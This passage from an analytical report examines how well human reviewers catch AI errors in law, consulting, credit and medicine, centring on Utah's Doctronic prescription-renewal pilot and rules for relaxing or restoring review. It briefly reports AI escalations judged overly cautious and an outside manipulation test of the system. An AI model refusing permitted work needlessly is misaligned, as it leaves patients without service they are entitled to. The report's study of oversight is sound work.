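The database also includes people who represent themselves, whose filings a lawyer may never have approved. It leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate the share of AI errors that lawyers catch. The AI tools' error rate is better known. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which AI research tools made for lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

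### Consultants and auditors

In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its A$440,000 fee for a report on the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a colleague's book that he had never heard of and that was outside her field. He found up to 20 errors, including a made-up quotation from a federal judge, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) puts the refund at A$98,000, about 22% of the fee.

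The revised report disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and its reference list had shrunk from 141 works to 127 (Jacobs, *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*). Deloitte and the government maintained that the substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge told The Guardian that the new version had five or more references in place of an invented one, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source (Futurism, *Consultants Forced to Pay Money Back After Getting Caught Using AI*). Like the Delaware lawyer, Deloitte may have corrected the citations without reconsidering the claims they were meant to support. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections in February 2026.

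A later Deloitte report, on merging universities in Western Australia, contained errors that a spreadsheet could have caught. For example, it gave the total of $514 million and $145 million in costs as $399 million instead of $659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. The state suspended Deloitte from most of its government work for three months and demanded the full A$166,000 fee back, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Deloitte called the errors minor and said they did not affect its cost-benefit analysis.

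Other large firms have had similar problems. Sixteen of 27 citations in an EY Canada report were to sources that did not exist, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*. Infobae reports that only five of the 45 citations in a KPMG study led to real sources. KPMG also cited a real 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway company was using AI agents, but the release did not mention AI. GPTZero, which found the errors at both firms, sells software that detects AI-written text and so benefits from the publicity.

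These were consulting reports, and clients mostly set the standard of review for such work by contract. Audits of company accounts have stricter rules because investors rely on them. Under the international auditing standard ISA 220, the partner in charge is responsible for supervising and reviewing the team's work. According to the standard's guidance, automation bias can weaken an auditor's scepticism.

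Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance in June 2025 on using AI in audits and documenting that use. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reports that the six largest British accounting firms had not formally monitored how AI affected the quality of their audits.

### Credit decisions and model risk

Bank supervisors focus more on the model than on the person who approves each loan. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American bank regulator issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a wrong or misused model. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent, informed people with enough influence to get the model changed.

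The guidance also covered overrides, in which staff ignore or reverse a model's output. Banks were to examine the reasons for overrides and track how those decisions turned out. If staff often overrode the model, or consistently improved on it, the bank probably needed to revise it. Tracking these outcomes comes closer to measuring what reviewers add than the medical rules described earlier do, since those rules don't require anyone to compare results before and after review.

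A bank can check only some of the cases in which a loan officer overrides its model. If the officer lends to someone the model would have refused, the bank learns whether that person repays, but if the officer refuses someone the model would have accepted, the bank usually doesn't learn whether they would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of these refused applicants, but it would have to accept some extra losses.

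American law requires lenders to give a refused applicant specific reasons, but it does not generally require a person to make the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly serious effect, such as the refusal of a loan. A lender can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the customer explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

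A lender can avoid these restrictions if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision takes effect. According to guidelines endorsed by the EU's data-protection authorities, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it does not count. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this test to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role to be little more than symbolic.

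The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22's restrictions to credit scores in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. A bank employee's signature on each refusal therefore doesn't exempt the score from Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows it.

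Even a careful loan officer would follow an accurate score most of the time, so a high rate of agreement does not show whether officers are reviewing applications carefully, just as a high approval rate does not show this for clinicians. A bank could test whether officers use other information in the file by hiding the score in a sample of applications or inserting wrong scores.

From 20 November 2026, an EU directive on consumer credit also requires member states to let consumers ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision when their credit assessment involves automated processing. This helps people who know they can ask, but many who are wrongly refused credit probably won't ask, as with appeals against insurers' denials.

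### Experiments outside medicine

Few published experiments have measured how many planted errors licensed lawyers or auditors catch in AI output. The closest evidence on consultants comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study of 758 Boston Consulting Group staff by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. About half advised a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would probably give a wrong answer unless the consultant combined figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of consultants were right without AI, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had some training in using it.

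If GPT-4 rarely led anyone to the right answer, these figures imply that it misled between about 17% and 30% of the consultants who would have been right alone. They were using a chatbot rather than approving a finished report, so they might have deferred to the AI more or less than someone approving a report would. But the result is consistent with the medical trials in which training did not prevent automation bias.

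The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did little to stop the discrimination. Discrimination may be especially hard for reviewers to catch because it is often visible only as a pattern across many applications.

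Auditors can also trust AI too little. In a 2022 experiment by Commerford and colleagues, auditors received evidence that contradicted an estimate in a client's accounts. Those who believed this evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who believed it came from a human specialist. Warning auditors only about trusting AI too much could make this problem worse.

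The choice of tool may matter as much as the reviewer. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete legal tasks without AI, with a general AI model or with a tool that draws on a legal database. Students using the legal tool submitted about as many invented sources or facts as those working without AI, while those using the general model submitted more. The students had little experience, so this is only weak evidence about practising lawyers.

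### How these professions differ from medicine

| Work | Can software find the errors? | When do they come to light? | Does an opponent look for them? | Who bears most of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | Invented cases and quotations, but not misread rulings | Often within days or weeks | Usually | The client, and the opponent who spends time on it |
| Consultant's report | Invented sources and wrong sums, but not weak reasoning | Weeks or months later, often by luck | Rarely | The client, and people affected by its decisions |
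| Credit decision | Missing or inconsistent data, but not all poor judgements | Months or years later for bad loans, perhaps never for wrong refusals | Rarely | The lender for bad loans, the applicant for wrong refusals |
| Reply to a patient | Some wrong doses and drug interactions, but few missed diagnoses | Hours to years later | No | The patient |

Lawyers have an advantage over doctors because their opponents have a reason to look for their errors. In Delaware, the other side found in five days what three people at the signer's firm had missed. Doctors have no such opponent, and a patient who receives a confident but wrong reply may not know enough to question it. Lawyers' errors may therefore be easier to find, so the large number of legal cases doesn't show that lawyers check AI less carefully than doctors do.

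An opponent is only a partial safeguard, even for lawyers. No opponent may read a contract or a letter of advice critically until a dispute arises years later. Opponents also have little reason to point out a missing argument that would have helped the lawyer's client, so omissions can go unnoticed in court as they do in medicine.

A lawyer who files false citations faces penalties, but the client can lose the case. The National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a New York lawyer who kept filing them after several warnings, until the court entered judgment against his client. A clinic's patients similarly depend on a reviewer they can't supervise.

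A clinic that already has a pharmacist check a sample of approved replies can make this check adversarial by giving the pharmacist credit for each real error they find. The pharmacist may then also object to correct replies, so a third person should decide which objections are valid.

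## Deciding whether to relax or remove the gate

Reviewing every output takes staff time and delays patients, so once an AI system has done well for some months, its managers will want to review less. They can stop approving outputs in advance and instead review every decision afterwards, then review only a sample, and finally review none. The harm this does depends on how many serious errors the AI makes and how many of them reviewers were catching. The best-documented attempt to loosen a gate in stages is in Utah, where Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions.

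### Utah's three phases

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can test a product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets Doctronic's system renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

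A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for a newer version of the prescription. The AI then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and follow-up blood tests, and either recommends the renewal or passes the request to a physician.

In phase one, a physician must approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians check every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In phase three, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. After phase one, physicians approve renewals in advance only when the AI passes a request on to them.

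Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication during phase one. The signed agreement contained no such rule, but the state later added one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets).

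Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first term was due to end in October 2026, and the pilot could continue after that only if the office made a new decision.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it and how often renewals reach the pharmacy without technical problems. Later phases add patient satisfaction, speed and the share of patients and pharmacists who ask for a physician. The agreement sets no passing figure for any of these measures. The state could therefore let Doctronic advance if physicians agreed with the AI 85% of the time, or refuse if they agreed 98% of the time, without breaching the agreement.

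Utah has since set numerical standards for other companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares Doctronic's agreement with that of Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the terms for Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each of Nolla's stages.

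| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Prescribing eight acne creams and gels |
| Approval in advance | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
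| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stop" |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to hand the patient over to a physician. An agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight, so it is useful to add a requirement of zero missed hard stops, which targets dangerous errors.

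Legion's standard allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI that physicians agree with 95% of the time in the long run would have less than a 1% chance of passing, so the test is strict. But reviewers who approve everything would let any AI pass. A high pass mark can also put pressure on reviewers if the company employs them, because each objection delays the company's move to the next phase.

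### What the early results measure

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. For 97% of the recommendations, either the first physician or a second one considered the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to physicians, who judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

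These figures measure agreement, which can be high even when the AI is often wrong. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose that in five of every 100 cases, the AI fails to ask about a new symptom that should rule out the drug. A physician who reads the same answers will probably approve all five, so the agreement rate stays high even though 5% of renewals are wrong. The AI may also be right when a physician disagrees. For example, a physician may want a blood test before renewing, and the test may show that the renewal was fine.

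Most renewal requests are also routine. If 95% of them are appropriate, software that approves everything will agree with a perfect physician 95% of the time. The physicians in these results worked with Doctronic. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, automation bias may also have raised the agreement rate.

The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician approved 91 and wanted more information on nine. The second physician agreed with the AI on about six of those nine, which brought the total to 97. Since nobody rechecked the 91 approvals, the second review could only raise the figure.

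If the second physician had checked all 100 cases and also objected to nine, the two physicians would have shared about three objections and each would have made six alone. Both would have approved only 85 of the 100 renewals. A rule that counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approves can make even a worthless review look good. If both physicians decided by tossing a coin, at least one would agree with the AI 75% of the time.

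Utah told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The example above fits this claim, since the two physicians would reach the same verdict in 88 of 100 cases. Such agreement suggests that the AI's judgement falls within the normal range of physicians' opinions about the same answers, but it can't show whether those answers were complete.

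The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. This is mildly reassuring, but a physician had approved every renewal, so the lack of incidents is evidence about the AI and the physician together. The report also mentions an outside test that found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system, but the office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

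The overly cautious escalations make up about 9% of all requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of them, but the state described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic does this, the AI will start approving borderline cases it used to escalate, and the earlier agreement rate will no longer apply. The count towards 250 should then start again, at least for the kinds of request affected.

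### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the pilot only after it launched. The board objected that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

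The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the AI must assess each patient much as a physician would. It considered the pilot safe because a physician was still reviewing every decision, and it invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

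The reply is a good argument against suspending phase one, but most of the board's concern applies to what comes afterwards. The American College of Physicians made this distinction in June, when it acknowledged that physicians were reviewing the AI's decisions in the current phase but objected to any plan for the AI to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

The board's medical objection also applies partly to existing practice. Doctronic claims in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks about side effects every time could be safer than the usual process even if it makes mistakes. The pilot can't show whether it is safer because it has no comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way.

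The state has responded to some of the criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records. Reviewers who can see the full record could find mistakes that don't show in the patient's answers to the AI. The state's slides for the board list better use of those records and outside validation of Doctronic's data among the improvements. In October the state announced a network of independent evaluators for clinical AI, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

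### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians find no serious error in the first 250 cases. The AI's true rate of serious errors could still be more than zero, because a rare error may not occur in so small a sample. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is roughly 3/*n*, or about 1.2% for 250 cases. At that rate, a service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a year would make 120 serious errors, so finding no serious errors in phase one does not rule out considerable harm.

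The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 35%, as the physicians who checked simulated replies to patients did, the bound rises to about 3.4%. Finding no serious errors is therefore weak evidence that they are rare if nobody has measured how many the reviewers catch.

Under the original agreement, the 250 patients could have been spread over about 191 drugs, an average of 1.3 each. In practice, common drugs such as statins would account for most requests, and many others would have none. One correct renewal provides almost no evidence about how well the AI handles that drug, since by the same formula its error rate could be as high as 95%. Pooling results across drugs is reasonable when the AI has to ask the same questions about each, as with two similar statins. It makes less sense to treat a good record with hay fever tablets as evidence about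 blood thinners.

The state's amendment is therefore an improvement. If the medication groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, phase one will cover 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250. The class of blood thinners and related drugs has only five drugs, so each would average 50 prescriptions. The heart and blood pressure class has about 40, so each would average about six. The upper bound for each class is still 1.2%, which may be acceptable for eye drops for itching but is too high for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

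Phase two adds more evidence, but the AI's errors can reach patients before physicians see them. The agreement sets no deadline for the retrospective review, although the state told the board in a letter that it takes place soon after the prescription is issued. A review within a few hours may be fast enough to stop the pharmacist from handing over the medicine, but by the time of a review a week later, the patient has already been taking it.

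By phase three, reviewers will see very few of the errors. If the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and 0.5% of them are seriously wrong, ten patients a month are at risk. A 5% sample contains 100 renewals and has a 39% chance of including at least one of the ten. A 10% sample has a 63% chance. If the AI renews only 200 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would contain ten cases, too few to be useful. The state would learn more by requiring a minimum number of checks as well as a percentage.

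### How Sweden tested less human reading

The Swedish mammography trial described earlier also reduced human review, but measured the effect better. Software scored each examination for cancer risk. One radiologist then read most examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed. Unlike an agreement rate, this outcome doesn't depend on whether radiologists accepted the AI's advice. If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, they agree, but doctors may still diagnose it when the woman finds a lump a year later.

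*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, among about 106,000 women. This 12% decrease could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept screening with AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly.

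The trial needed so many women because interval cancers are rare. A group of 250 women screened in the usual way would have, on average, fewer than one. The result also took years because the researchers had to wait for cancers to appear.

Since a radiologist still read every mammogram, the trial supports only a limited relaxation, from two readers to one for low-risk examinations.

A similar trial of prescription renewals could randomly assign patients to AI alone or to AI with a physician's approval, then count emergency visits over the next 90 days. If 2% of patients normally had such a visit, the trial would need about 19,200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 2.4%. One general practice couldn't enroll that many, but a state considering a permanent change in the law could require several companies to contribute patients.

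### The dispute over removing reviewers

The legal scholar Price warned that rushed health systems leave little room for careful oversight, and argues for testing medical AI with minimal oversight. A trial in which unhurried specialists check every output will overestimate the product's safety in a clinic where one nurse approves 60 outputs in a morning. If an AI system proves safe with minimal oversight, patients in the busiest clinics can benefit from it too. This is a strong argument for testing AI this way, but it doesn't imply that a hospital with good reviewers should stop using them.

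Results that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 make physician review look less useful for some tasks. Its AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI was right on 83% of very hard cases, and physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Suppose those physicians had to approve the AI's diagnoses on the hard cases. If on their own they would correctly diagnose 36% of the cases the AI got wrong, and they kept their answer three quarters of the time after seeing the AI's, they would catch 27% of its errors. By the earlier formula for residual errors, review would then help only if they replaced fewer than about 5.5% of the AI's correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Physicians who are usually wrong on such cases could easily exceed that. They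 would probably also do worse than 36% on the cases the AI got wrong.

Still, this is a calculation, and the published study compared the AI with physicians when each worked alone. A simulated case supplies accurate answers, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a drug or misunderstand the question. The AI was also wrong in about a fifth of the typical cases, so a better reviewer, perhaps a specialist rather than a generalist, would have many errors to catch.

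The American Medical Association opposes removing physicians. Its policy framework uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist people, not replace them. According to HealthDay, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools which practise medicine alone must be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and that he doubts they can meet them. The comparison is fair, but it requires measuring physicians' performance too. If physicians make more serious errors than the AI on the same renewals, keeping them in charge of each one needs some other justification.

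Accountability is one such justification, but a signature provides it only if the signer could have changed the outcome. In June 2026, *The Lancet* criticised symbolic oversight, in which a clinician is formally responsible for an AI system but has little chance to correct it. Utah's later phases seem open to this criticism because each renewal will carry a licensed physician's name, even if no physician saw it before it took effect. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't discipline a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber.

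Patients have other protections besides the named physician. The agreement leaves them free to sue, and the state requires companies in the programme to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover for AI errors. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor on the state's AI advisory group, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if errors injure patients, according to TechTarget's report on her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She also warns that companies may make major changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it received at first.

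Utah may soon replace these individual agreements with a general law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft the state published in November. The draft distinguishes three kinds of system: those that wait for a clinician's decision, those that act first under an approved protocol, and those that diagnose or prescribe without "meaningful review". A meaningful review must cover "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient. Checking a 10% sample or reviewing outputs the following week would not meet that definition.

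The draft would at least stop companies from presenting a physician's name alone as a review. But like the laws described earlier, its definition covers what the reviewer does, not how many errors they catch.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much harm reviewers prevent and how much they cause, which few organisations have measured. Both *The Lancet*'s criticism and Price's warning apply to gates with poor reviewers. A clinic can improve such a gate or remove it, and the better choice depends on whether the AI is safe without the gate.

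### A rule for relaxing the gate

A clinic can't tell from its logs whether the AI is very good or the reviewers are inattentive, so it should run a planted-error test before it considers relaxing the gate. If the reviewers fail, the clinic should improve the review first, since their approvals are not evidence that the AI is safe.

Take the group of practices from the example of fallback levels, which receives 400 renewal requests a day. It could relax the gate for one group of similar drugs at a time, when all of these conditions hold:

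- Clinicians who don't work for the vendor have judged a random sample of requests from the full record, without seeing the AI's answer.
- They found no more than two serious AI errors in 2,100 requests.
- The current reviewers prevented too little harm, after subtracting the harm from their false overrides, to justify the time and delay.
- The law allows the change, and the group has enough trained staff to restore the gate within a day.

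The second condition limits the rate of serious errors to about 0.3%, because an AI with that rate would pass only 5% of the time. An AI with a rate of 0.1% would pass about 65% of the time. Requiring no errors in 1,000 requests gives the same protection with less than half the work, but that AI would then pass only 37% of the time. The group must choose one design beforehand, because an unsafe AI has more than a 5% chance of passing if the group begins with 1,000 requests and keeps extending the test after each error.

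At six minutes per request, the larger test takes 210 hours of clinicians' time. That is a lot for one group of practices, but several groups could share the work if they use the same AI in the same way. The limit should depend on the drug. For hay fever tablets, a limit of 1% might be enough, and 300 requests without a serious error would meet it. For blood thinners, even 0.3% may be too high, and it may be sensible to keep the gate.

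When a drug group passes, the practices should move a random half of its requests to retrospective review on the same day and keep the other half in the gate for a few months. This will give them a fair test of whether requests outside the gate lead to more serious errors or urgent visits. If they don't, the drug group can move to sampled review.

### A rule for restoring it

Before the practices make the change, they should decide what would lead them to reverse it, because by the time something goes wrong, they will have got used to the extra time. In Utah's newer care pathway pilots, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's autonomy and returns every case to physician review. The Doctronic agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but specifies no event that would return it to an earlier phase.

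Suppose all the practices' renewals have moved to sampled review, and clinicians check a random 100 of each week's 2,000 requests, using the full record.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious error in the sample, or one that a patient or pharmacist reports | That drug returns to approval in advance the same day |
| Two serious errors within 300 sampled requests | All renewals return to approval in advance |
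| A change to the model, its questions or its threshold for approving | Affected drugs return until the new version passes the original test |
| Clinicians fall more than a week behind with the sample | The AI handles only as many requests as they can keep up with |

If the true rate of serious errors were 0.1%, the sample would contain one about every ten weeks, and returning one drug to the gate that often is tolerable. The chance of two or more errors in 300 sampled requests would be only about 4%, so a false alarm for the whole service would be uncommon. If the rate rose to 1%, the chance of two or more errors would be 80%.

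Checking 300 requests takes three weeks at 100 a week, and at an error rate of 1% the AI would make about 60 serious errors in that time. If the practices checked 300 requests a week, they would have the same chance of noticing the problem after about 20 errors. The size of the sample should therefore depend on how many patients the practices are willing to put at risk before they notice a problem. For some drugs, they may need so many checks that relaxing the gate saves little time.

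Software can withdraw the AI's autonomy when one of these events occurs, but a person should decide when to restore it. The drug group should first pass the original test again with new cases, because fixing the error that staff noticed doesn't show that the AI is otherwise safe.

Restoring the gate also takes staff, because full approval takes ten staff hours a day, while checking a sample of 100 a week at the same speed takes half an hour. If the practices dismiss their reviewers or let their skills lapse, they can't restore the gate when the sample shows they need it. They should include the cost of keeping enough clinicians practised at reviewing when they estimate how much relaxing the gate will save.
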